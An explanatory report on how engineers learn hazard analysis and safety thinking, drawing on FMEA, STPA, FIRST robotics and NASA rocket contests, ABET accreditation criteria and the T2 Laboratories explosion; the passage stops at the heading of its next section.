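# Where Young Engineers Learn Safety Thinking, and Where They Miss It

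## What does safety thinking mean in engineering?

Safety thinking in engineering is the habit of asking how a machine, product or industrial plant could hurt someone, and changing the design before it does. Aviation, defence and the chemical industry employ specialists in it. Other engineers learn it where they can, such as in a school robotics workshop, a degree course, a coding bootcamp, a licensing process or a first job, and what they learn varies a good deal. One student may learn to wear goggles at the drill press but not how to search a design for ways it could injure its user. Another may pass a course on that kind of search but say nothing when a manager skips it.

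A hazard is a condition or system state that can lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for what could go wrong and how to prevent it, done before any harm occurs.

High-school teams build battery-powered competition robots that weigh about 55 kg and lift game pieces with a motorised arm. One hazard is the arm moving under power while someone's hand is within its reach. A loose cable is only a possible cause of that hazard. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) warns beginners not to confuse the two, because a team that records a broken component as the hazard tends to overlook the other causes. It also excludes from hazards any state that a machine needs in order to do its job. Being in flight is not a hazard for an aircraft, even though it could crash, because aircraft have to fly. For the same reason, the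 arm's movement is a hazard only when a person is in the way.

Engineers need a scale for rating risk. US military programmes use the one in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), where a table combines a severity category and a probability level to give a risk level. If the arm could crush a hand and leave a permanent partial disability, the severity is "Critical". If such an accident is likely sometime in the robot's life, the risk level is "Serious". If the accident is so improbable that the team can assume it will never happen, the level drops to "Medium". Reducing the probability further does not lower the level, and the hazard keeps a risk level unless the team removes it altogether.

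### Four things that go by the name of safety

Workshop safety protects the people who build or operate something. For the robot team, it means wearing goggles, keeping a guard on the band saw and disconnecting the battery before anyone reaches into the machine. System safety means designing the product so that it does not harm its users or the public. The team has to consider how fast the robot's arm moves, what stops it and who can stand near it. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how a group treats hazards when nobody is checking. It affects what the team does when the guard over the arm's gears is in the way of a repair four minutes before a match. Public welfare responsibility is an engineer's professional duty to protect the safety, health and welfare of the public. If the students sold their arm as a kit and then found that it could trap fingers, this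 duty would require them to warn the buyers, even if the warning ended the business.

A person can learn any one of these without the others, and teachers often cover them separately. The Institute of Industrial and Systems Engineers (IISE), a professional society, outlines the field in *Safety*. The outline lists machine safeguarding under hazard control, and has separate entries for ethics, safety culture and hazard analysis under management.

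Companies can make the same split, as BP did at its American refineries. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at the company's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), whose members included Nancy Leveson, found that BP had worked hard on personal safety, which covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and had cut its injury rates significantly. It had not put the same effort into process safety, the system safety of chemical plants, which aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. Managers then took the falling injury rates as a sign that the plants were under control. The panel also found a cultural problem at all five refineries, where people had learned to tolerate serious departures from safe operating practice. Its brief excluded the causes of the explosion, so its findings describe only how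 BP managed hazards in general.

### FMEA: starting from the parts

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, is the older of two methods that recur in engineering courses. A team lists how each part can fail and what effect each failure would have, then ranks the failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a health-services paper on whether the method's results are valid, describes the usual steps. The organiser picks a high-risk process and assembles a team from several disciplines. The team draws the process as a flowchart, identifies possible failures with their causes and effects, and then scores each failure.

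The score combines three ratings, each from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection runs the opposite way from what its name suggests: a high number means that the team would probably miss the fault until it did damage. The product is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Here are three rows for the robot, with ratings invented for illustration.

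| Part and failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm position sensor: cable works loose | Arm swings past its limit and hits someone | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Battery lead: insulation wears through | Short circuit, burns or fire | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |
| Wheel hub: screw loosens | Robot drifts and loses the match | 3 | 6 | 6 | 108 |

The team addresses the sensor cable first by adding an interlock, a circuit that cuts power to the arm motor whenever the sensor signal drops out or the arm reaches the end of its travel. Runaway swings become rarer, and a warning light makes the fault obvious. The new score is 8 × 2 × 2 = 32. Severity stays at 8 because the arm would still hit just as hard if the interlock failed.

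The lower rows of the table show a problem with the arithmetic, because a possible fire and a lost match both score 108. The ratings are ordinal numbers, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them. An 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and an article in Quality Digest calls multiplying such numbers an invalid operation for that reason. If the team rated the severity of a lost match 4 instead of 3, every injury would still rank above it and the order of severity would be unchanged, yet the wheel would score 144 and overtake the fire. The possible scores are also unevenly spaced. The highest is 1,000, followed by 900, 810, 800 and 729, and only 120 different values can occur.

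Carmakers have moved away from multiplying the three ratings. The joint handbook from the American and German industry bodies, AIAG and VDA, instead has engineers look up the ratings together in a table, so that multiplication cannot mask a high severity, according to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a vendor's guide. Going through a machine part by part still turns up faults that nobody had thought about, and the list of faults is useful even where the ranking is unreliable.

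### STPA: starting from control

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a possible failure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that are unsafe in some context, even if no part fails. Leveson and Thomas, who teach STPA, divide it into four steps.

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the robot, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is the arm moving under power while any part of a person is within its reach. The analyst then restates the hazard as a design constraint that the arm must not move under power while anyone is within reach.

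The next step is to model who or what controls the arm. A student driver presses keys on a laptop, which sends commands by radio to a computer on the robot. That computer stores a target angle for the arm, compares it with the angle measured by a sensor at the pivot, and runs the motor until the two match. Commands travel down from the driver to the computer to the motor, while feedback travels up from the sensor to the computer and then to the driver's screen. The driver can also look at the robot. Each controller acts on what Leveson and Thomas call a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls. The computer's process model includes the arm's angle, the target and whether the robot is switched to "enabled", but nothing about hands.

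The third step is to go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. There are four ways:

- a controller fails to give a command that safety requires, such as "stop" when someone steps in;
- it gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops a continuing command too soon or keeps it up too long.

One entry for the robot describes the onboard computer commanding the arm to rise while a student's hand is inside the mechanism. The entry has to include the circumstances because the robot is meant to raise its arm. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar industrial case in an analysis of motorised factory vehicles, where an operator gives the drive command while a worker is handling parts that are about to move.

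Last, the analyst works out how it could happen. During practice a game piece jams the arm halfway up. The driver disables the robot, and a teammate reaches in to pull the piece free. Across the room another student wants to test the wheels and enables the robot again. The computer still has the old target angle stored, and because the arm is below that angle, it drives the arm upward.

No component in this story failed. The sensor gave the right angle, the radio delivered the command, and the program and the motor did what their designers intended. The interlock does not trip, because the sensor signal is healthy and the arm is well within its travel. The control should be redesigned so that it clears the stored target whenever the robot goes to "disabled", requires a fresh command before the arm moves, and lets students test the wheels without powering the arm.

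When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals in its touchdown sensors. Engineers expected such noise, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The software shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) analyses a similar spacecraft case, in which the computer disables the thrusters while the craft is still in the air because its process model is wrong.

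STPA's advantage in finding such cases is less certain than its advocates suggest. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that FMEA and other older methods found, plus many more, and at lower cost. They are promoting their own method, and for evidence they cite presentations at workshops that their own university hosts. A careful FMEA team could also write "arm moves when someone re-enables the robot" in its table, although nothing in the method prompts anyone to think of it. Separate support for the underlying point comes from an earlier review of more than 370 accident and incident reports from aviation, railways and the car industry, which Gleirscher and Nyokabi (2018) draw on in *Safety Practice and its Practitioners*. The reports listed human error and faulty specifications as causes more often than programming mistakes, although many gave little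 information about subtler causes.

STPA is also slow. The factory-vehicle analysis took an eight-person team and a trained facilitator three weeks and about 300 hours. A student team with a robot to finish will do a much smaller analysis, if its contest's rules require one. But STPA does cover software and human operators from the start, which is why it also attracts people who assess AI systems.

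### Goggles, a guard or a different arm

The *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), ranks the ways to deal with a hazard once it has been found. From generally most to least effective, they are eliminating the hazard, substituting something safer, adding engineering controls such as barriers, changing how people work, and providing protective equipment.

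Goggles belong at the bottom because they stop a splinter of metal from reaching an eye only if the student wears them every time, and they don't protect a hand in the mechanism. A fixed guard over the arm's gears protects everyone who comes near, including untrained visitors, but it can still come off. In the factory with the motorised vehicles, the analysts learned that workers elsewhere in the company had bypassed safety scanners that held up production. If a worker switched a scanner off and forgot to switch it back on, the next operator would unknowingly work without its protection.

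Procedures depend on people too. Disconnecting the battery before reaching in is a small version of lockout/tagout, the industrial routine in which a worker locks off a machine's power and keeps the key. A United Auto Workers study that Leveson and Thomas cite attributed 83 of 414 deaths among the union's members between 1973 and 1995 to inadequate lockout/tagout.

A redesign changes what the arm can do. The energy of a moving mass grows with the square of its speed, so gearing the arm to move half as fast cuts the energy of a blow to a quarter. If that lowers the severity rating from 8 to 4, the FMEA score becomes 4 × 4 × 6 = 96, three times the interlock's score, so the interlock ranks better. But the slower arm would also hit less hard in the accident with the jammed game piece, where the interlock does not act. Under the Department of Defense's standard, design can eliminate a hazard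 but training, warnings and protective equipment cannot, and the standard advises against relying on those measures alone for the most severe hazards.

A team can choose from more of these answers if it considers safety early. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage, and the hardest to fit into an existing process. Students who first hear about safety after the robot is finished are left with measures such as standing back and wearing goggles.

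### What a study can measure

To find out whether safety teaching works, an evaluator has to measure the knowledge, skill, behaviour or attitude of the people who received it.

Knowledge is the easiest part of safety thinking to measure. A test can ask students to tell a hazard from its cause, or to work out a risk priority number. A good mark shows that they remember the material, but not whether they would use it. Testing skill comes closer to measuring safety thinking. A researcher might give students an unfamiliar robot and an hour to list its hazards, then compare their lists with an expert's. But the instruction to look for hazards makes the task much easier, and at work there may be nobody to give it. The expert's list is also a matter of judgement, and a simple count rewards students who write down everything they can think of.

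Behaviour matters most in the end, including whether the team disconnects the battery, refits the guard, or holds back a robot that is not ready. Observers can watch for these things, but people behave better when they are watched. Counting injuries avoids that problem, but serious injuries are rare. If one team in a thousand has a serious arm injury in a season, a study that follows 100 teams has about a 90 per cent chance of recording none, whatever the teams have learned. Injury counts can also track the wrong hazard, as they did at BP. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found that reliance on them had helped create a false sense of confidence.

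Attitude is how much someone cares about safety and whose job they think it is. Researchers nearly always measure it by asking people, and self-report has several weaknesses. Students can tell which answer their teacher hopes for. Agreeing on a questionnaire that safety comes before winning is much easier than pulling a robot out of a final after a season's work. People who care about safety are more likely to fill in a voluntary survey. A course can also change the standard students use to rate themselves. Someone who rates her own grasp of hazards at 7 out of 10 before a course and 6 afterwards may have learned a great deal, including how much she had been missing.

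Professionals' answers need the same caution. Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 people who work on safety-critical systems, using an online questionnaire, and concluded that safety decisions rest mainly on expert opinion and on what people remember from earlier projects. This is good evidence of how practitioners see their work, but to find out how they actually decide, someone would have to observe the meetings where they make decisions. Many surveys ask people what they do, or would do, about a hazard. Those answers are also self-reports, though they may look like data on behaviour.

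## What do student robotics and design competitions teach about hazards?

For some engineers, the first dangerous machine they build is an entry in a student competition. FIRST, an American non-profit, is one of the biggest organisers of these contests. High-school students in its FIRST Robotics Competition build a large robot for a new game each year, and students in grades 7 to 12 build smaller ones for the FIRST Tech Challenge. According to *Bridging Gaps in Robotics Education* (Zhang and Frye, 2025), the Tech Challenge alone has drawn about 87,400 students from 67 countries and regions in recent seasons.

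FIRST mostly teaches workshop safety. Its organisers have analysed many of the robot's own hazards in advance and written construction rules to address them, which students follow. University rocket teams in a NASA contest do more of the analysis themselves. It is hard to say how much any of these students learn, because the best direct evidence is a small survey at one university, and a ten-year study of FIRST participants measured other things.

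### What FIRST asks of a team

In its safety manual, FIRST (2025) requires safety glasses for anyone near a running robot or in the pit, the area where teams repair their robots between matches. It also requires closed shoes and tells students to secure loose hair, clothing and jewellery around rotating machinery. Its advice on gloves teaches students that the right protection depends on the hazard. They should wear chemical-resistant gloves to handle chemicals but no gloves at a drill press, because the machine can catch the glove and pull the hand in.

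The robot's 12-volt battery contains sulphuric acid. Teams must cover its exposed terminals, because a metal tool lying across them could make the battery explode, and they must never lift it by its leads. A battery with visible damage is unusable. A dropped battery may have a crack too fine to see and leak later, so FIRST advises teams to inspect batteries before and after each round and to keep baking soda nearby to neutralise the acid.

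Before anyone works on the robot, the team should open the main circuit breaker, unplug the battery, let out any compressed air, release stretched springs and lower any raised mechanism. This routine would prevent the jammed-arm accident described earlier, in which a student reaches into a disabled robot and someone across the room enables it again. FIRST calls unplugging the battery a best practice but allows work on a live robot when necessary. When a team enables its robot, FIRST wants enough clear space for any mechanism "to move unexpectedly to its full extent".

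FIRST encourages, but does not require, teams in the larger contest to appoint a student safety captain. The captain learns about common risks from a mentor, inspects the workshop and the pit, writes a team safety programme and passes concerns to adults. At events, volunteers called Safety Managers watch how teams work and coach them.

The manual does not require FMEA or any other written hazard analysis. The closest equivalent is a 19-question checklist, mostly about tools, chemicals, wiring, protective equipment and pit tidiness. Two questions concern energy stored in the robot, and none covers how the robot's design could hurt someone. Teams are supposed to write a corrective action plan for every "no", but one question is whether the electrical outlets are overloaded. A student who understood the hazard would notice the mistake, but a team that followed the instructions literally would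 write a plan if the outlets were fine and do nothing if they were overloaded.

In the sample action plan, someone had stood on stacked crates to put up a shelf, so the team switched to a small ladder. This is sensible, but it responds to a problem somebody had already noticed, and hazard analysis is meant to find problems before anyone notices them. In the 2024–25 edition, FIRST asked mentors to use "hazard-based safety engineering principles" with their students. The October 2025 edition shortened the phrase to "safety engineering principles" and does not explain how to apply them. It also dropped a section on online courses in subjects such as fire extinguishers, power tools and lockout/tagout.

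### Hazards that the rules settle in advance

FIRST describes the safety manual as guidance and puts the rules it enforces at events in a separate game manual each year. FIRST's *2026 REBUILT Game Manual* bans flammable gases, hydraulic fluid, mercury switches, lead, exposed sharp edges, loose ballast and circuits above 24 volts from the robot. A robot must pass inspection before it can play. Students bring it in with the power off, the air pressure released and the springs relaxed, and inspectors allow power only for checks that need it. At least one student must be there, so adults cannot handle the inspection alone.

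Some of the rules go beyond workshop safety. People must be able to remove game pieces from the robot while it is disabled and powered off. FIRST's stated reason is to clear the field quickly and safely after a match, but the rule also addresses the jammed arm at the design stage, because a team that follows it never needs to power the robot to free a stuck piece. Each driver station has an emergency stop button. Lights on the field turn purple when it is safe for staff to enter and green when it is safe for everyone.

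These rules read like the results of a hazard analysis that the students didn't do themselves. A team can learn that 24 volts is the limit and pass inspection without asking what a higher voltage would do, or what else on the robot could hurt someone. One general rule does leave them some thinking to do, because it forbids any part that is unsafe or causes an unsafe condition.

This approach has limits when it comes to software. Both contests require re-inspection if a team changes its robot after passing, and the FIRST Tech Challenge has teams demonstrate their changes. The larger contest, however, exempts code revisions unless they significantly change the robot's size, weight, legality or safety. The accident with the jammed arm came from code that kept an old target angle. A student who rewrites the arm control between matches has to recognise that the change affects safety, or nobody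 else may check it. STPA trains people to make this kind of judgement, which a list of banned materials does not help with.

### Prizes for safety

The FIRST Robotics Competition used to offer teams a prize for safety. In *Safety Update*, Guthrie (2020) described the "UL Safety Award", named after the product-testing company where she was a vice president. Judges chose the winner with safety advisors from UL.

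FIRST dropped its safety award before the 2022 season. Hanlon (2021), in *Judging & Award Updates for the 2022 Season*, explained that the award had recognised only one team's safety activities, and that FIRST wanted every team to pay attention to safety. Teams would now have to show a culture of safety to be eligible for any team award.

This changed the incentive, because a prize gives only the few teams that might win it a reason to do much more than the minimum, while a condition of entry gives every team a reason to reach the minimum, provided that judges turn away teams that fall short. Hanlon did not set out a standard for judges to apply.

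Two people who ran team safety programmes objected in comments under the announcement. A student safety captain wrote that fewer teams were making an effort now that there was no reward, and that she or he had started a petition with another team's captain. A mentor whose team followed an international workplace safety standard reported overhearing an older student tell the safety captain that there had been no need to wear the mask because nobody cared. Hanlon replied that FIRST would reconsider the decision over the summer. When a reader asked about the award again in October 2023, Johnson (2023) answered in *2024 Safety Animation Award Theme & Safety Manual Now Available!* that FIRST was not considering bringing it back.

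The comments are evidence that the prize motivated some people, but they come from those who had put the most into winning it. Their claim would be hard to test even with good records, because FIRST had run the 2021 season remotely and planned 2022 as a return to normal events. If teams were less careful in 2022, either the missing prize or the lack of practice could explain it.

Two safety honours survived, the Safety All Star and the Safety Animation Award. For the Safety All Star, teams vote by card for a safety captain who has impressed them, and the Safety Managers pick one on each main day of competition. Each winner gets a small token. The Safety Animation Award goes to an animated film of at most 40 seconds. FIRST's 2026 theme for the award was "Unearth Safety!", and the winning team in the larger contest received $500 towards its next registration fee.

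The animation award mainly rewards film-making. FIRST's *2026 Safety Animation Award Winner and Finalists* describes it as one of two awards for "outstanding artistic and technical achievement in animation". A team with a careless workshop could win it. The films may do some good, since FIRST shows the best ones at every event during the playoffs, but watching a safety message is very different from examining your own robot for hazards.

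### Rocket teams that write the analysis themselves

NASA runs a nine-month contest called Student Launch, in which teams design, build and fly a high-powered rocket with a payload. Any US college can apply, and younger students can qualify through two other rocketry contests. NASA reviews each team's preliminary design, critical design, flight readiness and launch readiness before the final flight, and eliminates any team that fails a review.

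Written hazard analysis has been part of the contest for years. NASA's 2015 handbook had a ten-page introduction to hazard analysis, followed by an example. The list of abbreviations in NASA's *2024 Student Launch Handbook & Request for Proposal* (2023) includes both FMEA and "personnel hazard analysis", and teams' reports have chapters on each. A personnel hazard analysis covers how people could get hurt while building and launching the rocket, and the FMEA covers how the rocket and its systems could fail.

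One team at the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering in Florida gave 18 pages of its preliminary design review to safety. The review included a personnel hazard analysis and four failure modes and effects analyses (FMEAs), which covered the payload, the launch vehicle, the recovery system and the environment. In the next review, the team included both kinds of analysis again and added 12 pages of checklists for packing, assembly, launch and after the flight. Some students start earlier, at the proposal stage. A 2026 rocket proposal from Florida State University Panama City has a section on hazard analysis methods and a plan for safety briefings.

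When a team looks for hazards matters as much as the paperwork. A team that analyses a preliminary design can still remove a hazard by changing the design, while a robotics team that brings a finished machine to inspection mostly has to work around it.

Another rocket report from the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering shows how students can adapt the method. The team planned to use nitrous oxide in its motor and to move the tank on a dolly with ratchet straps. Its FMEA refers to eight phases, from setting up the systems through ignition and flight to fetching the rocket after it lands, and the team calculated a risk level to decide which failures matter most. Here are three entries for such a rocket, invented for illustration except for the phases, which come from the report.

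| Phase | Failure | Who is exposed | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems set-up | A strap slips and the nitrous oxide tank falls | Students moving the tank | Crushed foot, or a broken valve and a violent jet of gas |
| Recovery system deployment | The parachute stays packed | Anyone under the flight path | Rocket comes down at high speed |
| Recovery | A charge meant to release the parachute goes off late | The student picking up the rocket | Burns or a blast injury |

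Sorting failures by phase, as these rows do, makes a team think about who is standing where, which a plain list of parts does not. The last row describes the same hazard for the rocket as the jammed arm did for the robot. The machine has stopped moving and looks safe, so someone walks up to it. If the team's only answer is "approach with caution", a reviewer can see that the students have found the hazard but left the person on the spot to deal with it. An outside switch that disarms the charge would be better. If the team claims that a measure lowers the risk from high to low, the reviewer can ask what test supports the claim.

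Other university contests have asked for written analysis. Formula SAE, where students build small race cars, has in past seasons required teams with electric cars to submit an FMEA of the high-voltage system. Chem-E-Car, a contest for small vehicles powered by chemical reactions, has used a job safety assessment, which lists the hazards of each step in a task. That format suits the people handling the chemicals but is less useful for finding out how a product might harm its eventual users.

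None of this guarantees that students learn to think about hazards. A team can adapt last year's tables, or hand the whole safety chapter to one member while the others design the rocket. One way to find out is to compare a team's successive reviews and count how many hazards changed the design and how many only added a line to a checklist.

### What 93 team members knew

*Safety Awareness* (Altabbakh, AlKazimi and colleagues, 2015) surveyed members of student design teams at Missouri University of Science and Technology, where such teams build race cars, concrete canoes, robots and aircraft. Nearly all of the 93 online responses came from engineering students. The questions covered training, knowledge, attitudes and how safety-conscious the students thought they were.

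Ninety-seven per cent of students reported some safety training, but that could mean a first-aid course or a high school shop class. Fewer than 30 per cent had received any formal training. The text says that only 47 per cent of students could identify the safety requirements for work in a laboratory or workshop, such as protective equipment, machine guards and evacuation procedures. That figure may instead be an average score, because the study plan called for researchers to score the percentage of correct answers.

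The findings on attitude are much weaker. Asked to describe their attitude to safety, 70 per cent of students left the answer blank. The other 30 per cent, about 28 people, said they followed safety procedures, about 20 of them occasionally and about 8 only when someone made them. Altabbakh and colleagues concluded that students take short cuts when nobody supervises them, but they did not observe anyone working. The blanks are also hard to interpret. In one of the attitude questions, students who thought protective equipment unnecessary were asked to explain why, so a student who thought it necessary would have had nothing to write. The paper does not identify which question so many students skipped.

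The paper also contradicts itself about how the students rated themselves. It reports that 58 per cent considered themselves safety-conscious, and then that most rated themselves neutral.

The survey covers one campus, and the paper gives no response rate, so we can't tell how the 93 respondents differ from teammates who didn't answer. It also has no comparison group. If students outside the teams knew less, the teams may have taught their members something. The survey is fairly good evidence that people can work in a team's machine shop for some time without learning basic workshop rules. Its knowledge questions cover only those rules, not whether students who build race cars know how the car might injure its driver.

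### Ten years after FIRST

Researchers at Brandeis University followed FIRST participants for ten years and compared them with students from advanced mathematics and science classes. The *FIRST Longitudinal Study Final Report* adjusts for gender, race, honours courses, family income and parents' support for science and engineering. Five attitude scales covered interest in science and engineering, activities in those fields, career plans, sense of identity and perceived knowledge. The researchers also tracked college courses, degree subjects, jobs and income.

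Of the FIRST participants, 61 per cent majored in engineering or computer science, against 26 per cent of the comparison group. Some of that gap may exist because teenagers who sign up to build robots probably like engineering already. Even so, these contests reach many future engineers and programmers, so what they teach about hazards matters beyond the contest.

The five scales measure enthusiasm for technical work and confidence in it. Safety was not one of the outcomes, so a person can score high on every scale while giving little thought to who might get hurt. When the researchers asked about lasting effects outside science and engineering, participants most often mentioned leadership, teamwork, problem-solving, communication and public speaking. Some of those skills could help an engineer who has to tell a manager that a design is dangerous. Several former participants described learning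 to stand their ground or speak up for others, but they were talking about careers and working relationships in general.

### Habit, display and the clock

The main argument for contests is that students practice safety steps repeatedly. After every match, a robotics team cuts the power, releases stored energy and checks for dangling parts before anyone lifts the robot. Students do this with their own machine, among friends who will notice if they forget. Few classroom exercises give them so much practice. The contests also give teenagers real responsibility. A safety captain inspects a workshop that other people use, and a rocket team has to defend its design to NASA staff.

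Yet contests reward other things more directly than safety. Zhang and Frye collected 451 survey responses from FIRST Tech Challenge teams over two seasons to find what distinguished teams that reached the world championship. According to their abstract, these teams worked 9 to 12 hours a week. Success was also associated with off-season activities, technical training in subjects such as programming and computer-aided design, and training in documentation and presentation. Safety training is not among the listed factors, so a coach using the findings to plan a season would see no reason in them to spend an evening on hazards. FIRST itself warns that excitement at events can "overshadow common sense and safety fundamentals".

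Safety behaviour is easiest to enforce when it is easy to see. A volunteer at the entrance can check safety glasses in a second, and FIRST makes them compulsory. Finger injuries are among the most common at its events, according to its safety manual, but FIRST only "highly recommends" that people protect their hands. The difference may be justified, because losing an eye is worse than cutting a finger. But organisers can learn little from students' safety glasses about whether a robot's arm can trap a hand, just as BP could learn little from falling injury rates about the risk of explosions at its refineries.

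FIRST's manual tells participants to report every injury and illness to the medical staff at an event, but it gives no injury counts. Interpreting such counts would also require knowing how many hours people spent around robots, how serious the injuries were, and whether teams reported them consistently. Altabbakh and colleagues cite the death of a Yale student whose hair caught in a lathe, which shows what is at stake in a student workshop. That risk is a good reason to teach workshop rules strictly, but it is not evidence of how well a contest teaches them.

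To test the contests fairly, researchers would need to follow students from before they joined a team until after they left, along with similar students who never joined, and ask both groups to find the hazards in a machine they had not seen before. They would also need to record what each student did on the team. The Brandeis researchers found that participants who had helped build the robot scored higher on all five of their attitude scales. Keener students may choose that job, but the result is a reason to ask whether a safety captain's teammates learn anything from the captain's work. In their final report, the Brandeis researchers wrote that they were planning a new evaluation of FIRST and had not yet decided what it would measure.

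## How much hazard analysis do engineering degrees contain?

The amount of hazard analysis in an engineering degree depends mostly on the subject. Nearly all chemical engineering students in the United States study process hazards, and many carry out a formal hazard analysis before they graduate. Mechanical and aerospace engineering students can earn an accredited degree without learning any method of hazard analysis. Chemical engineering became an exception after an explosion in Florida killed four people in 2007, and its departments' response is useful evidence of how far accreditation can change teaching.

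### What ABET requires

ABET accredits engineering and computing degrees in the United States. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) lists seven abilities that every engineering degree must aim to teach, two of which concern safety. Students must learn to design things that meet a need "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare", as well as economic, environmental and cultural factors. They must also learn to recognise their ethical and professional responsibilities and to make informed judgements about the wider effects of their work.

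A university can meet both requirements without teaching a hazard analysis method such as FMEA or STPA. Students designing a footbridge consider public safety when they follow the building code's rules on loads. A seminar about an engineer who reported a dangerous fault covers ethical responsibility. Both are worth doing, but neither makes students search an unfamiliar design for ways it could hurt someone.

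ABET specifies subject areas and leaves the choice of courses to universities. A degree needs at least 30 credit hours of mathematics and science, 45 of engineering, and a major final design project that takes account of engineering standards and several constraints. Safety is not among the 19 constraints ABET lists as examples, which include aesthetics and usability, but ABET's definition of design does include considering risks.

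Some fields have extra criteria of their own, and these differ widely.

| Degree | What the extra criteria require on safety |
|---|---|
| Chemical | The hazards of the processes that students learn to design, analyse and control |
| Construction | Applying knowledge of safety, along with scheduling, equipment and cost |
| Mining | Design tasks that deal with health and safety |
| Fire protection | Protecting the public from fire |
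| Civil | Explaining an engineer's responsibilities, including safety |
| Aerospace, mechanical, robotics, nuclear | No mention of safety or hazards |

Nuclear engineering students may still learn about reactor accidents, despite the last row, because departments can teach more than ABET demands and must still meet its general requirements. But a student who built a robot arm at school could go on to a robotics degree whose extra criteria cover sensors, motors and control systems but not the danger of the arm hitting something. The criteria can also use "risk" to mean something other than physical danger. For systems engineering, ABET suggests risk analysis as a possible topic and explains in brackets that it means risks to cost, schedule and performance.

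### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

In 1996 a chemist and a chemical engineer founded T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, to blend solvents. They later decided to make a petrol additive whose ingredients included sodium metal. Neither had worked with reactive chemical processes before, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

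The chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre vessel and saw nothing alarming, but his tests never went above 193°C. Above about 199°C, the sodium begins to react with the solvent, and this reaction is far more violent than the one T2 wanted.

The production reactor held about 9,300 litres, and larger vessels are harder to cool. A vessel with 9,300 times the volume of another of the same shape has only about 440 times the surface, so each square centimetre of wall has to carry away about 21 times as much heat. T2's first full-size batch, in January 2004, produced unexpected heat, and the owners added cooling to that step. In the fifth batch the reaction ran away, as heat sped it up and the faster reaction produced still more heat. The tenth batch also overheated, but less severely. After the eleventh, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully,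 and the following year T2 increased the batch size by a third.

On December 19, 2007, during batch 175, the operator reported a cooling problem. Ten minutes after a colleague phoned the owners for help, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 640 kg of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the chemical engineer who co-owned the company, and injured 32, including 28 people who worked at nearby businesses.

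Chemical engineers have a method for finding this kind of hazard, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team goes through the plant section by section and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. Each combination is a deviation from normal operation, and the team works out what could cause it and what would follow. Here is an illustrative entry for T2's cooling water, using facts the investigators established afterwards.

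| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Possible action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Supply valve sticks shut, or mineral scale blocks the pipe | Mixture passes 199°C and bursts the reactor | Relief disc set to open at about 28 bar, too high to help | Add a backup water supply and a disc that opens at about 5 bar |

During a HAZOP, considering "more temperature" would have led someone to ask what happened above 193°C. The owners had no data above that temperature, so the HAZOP itself could not have revealed the problem with the sodium and the solvent, but they could have found it with a laboratory test.

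The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the root cause of the explosion at T2 Laboratories was the company's failure to recognise the hazard of a runaway reaction. It listed two contributing causes, a cooling system with no backup and an inadequate pressure relief system. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *CSB Releases Final T2 Laboratories Explosion Report* (2009), the Board concluded that the owners were probably unaware of the danger despite their degrees, and that most US chemical engineering degrees did not specifically cover how to recognise or manage reactive hazards.

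Nobody can know whether a course would have prevented the explosion at T2. The owners could have noticed the warning in the fifth batch without a degree. They were also short of money, bought a used reactor and ran parts of the cooling system until they broke. But the gap in training was not limited to one person. The plant manager was also a chemical engineer, and T2 hired two more in 2006 to run the process. Many other companies had accidents involving reactive chemicals too. An earlier study by the Board identified 167 over two decades.

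### Seven words in the criteria

The Board asked ABET and the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), which leads on ABET's criteria for the field, to make awareness of reactive hazards part of every chemical engineering degree. Chemical Online (2009) reported that AIChE officials soon planned a meeting with ABET. *Process safety in the classroom* (Dee, Cox and Ogle, 2015) reports that ABET approved a change in October 2011 and began applying it in its 2012–13 reviews. Chemical engineering degrees already had to cover the design, analysis and control of processes, and ABET added "including the hazards associated with these processes".

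The addition goes further than the U.S. Chemical Safety Board requested in one way, because it covers fires and toxic releases as well as reactive chemicals. But it applies only to chemical engineering and closely related degrees, and it governs what the curriculum includes, not how well students learn it. The Board's *CSB Applauds AIChE's Response to Including Reactive Hazard Awareness* therefore overstates the change when it describes it as requiring "proficiency" across a broad range of engineering disciplines. A department could try to comply with a few lectures on famous explosions. AIChE (2023) also advises the people who evaluate these degrees to avoid "strict, narrow interpretations" of the standards.

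ABET could have adopted a more demanding proposal at the time. In February 2010, Safety and Chemical Engineering Education (SAChE), a programme that has supplied universities with teaching materials since 1992, published eight recommendations, which Harding, Harding and Montagna list in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety*. One is that graduates should be proficient in at least one procedure for identifying hazards, which ABET could have checked by looking at students' analyses. ABET's proposed criteria for reviews in 2027–28 keep the clause on hazards and still do not name a method.

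### What chemical engineering departments teach now

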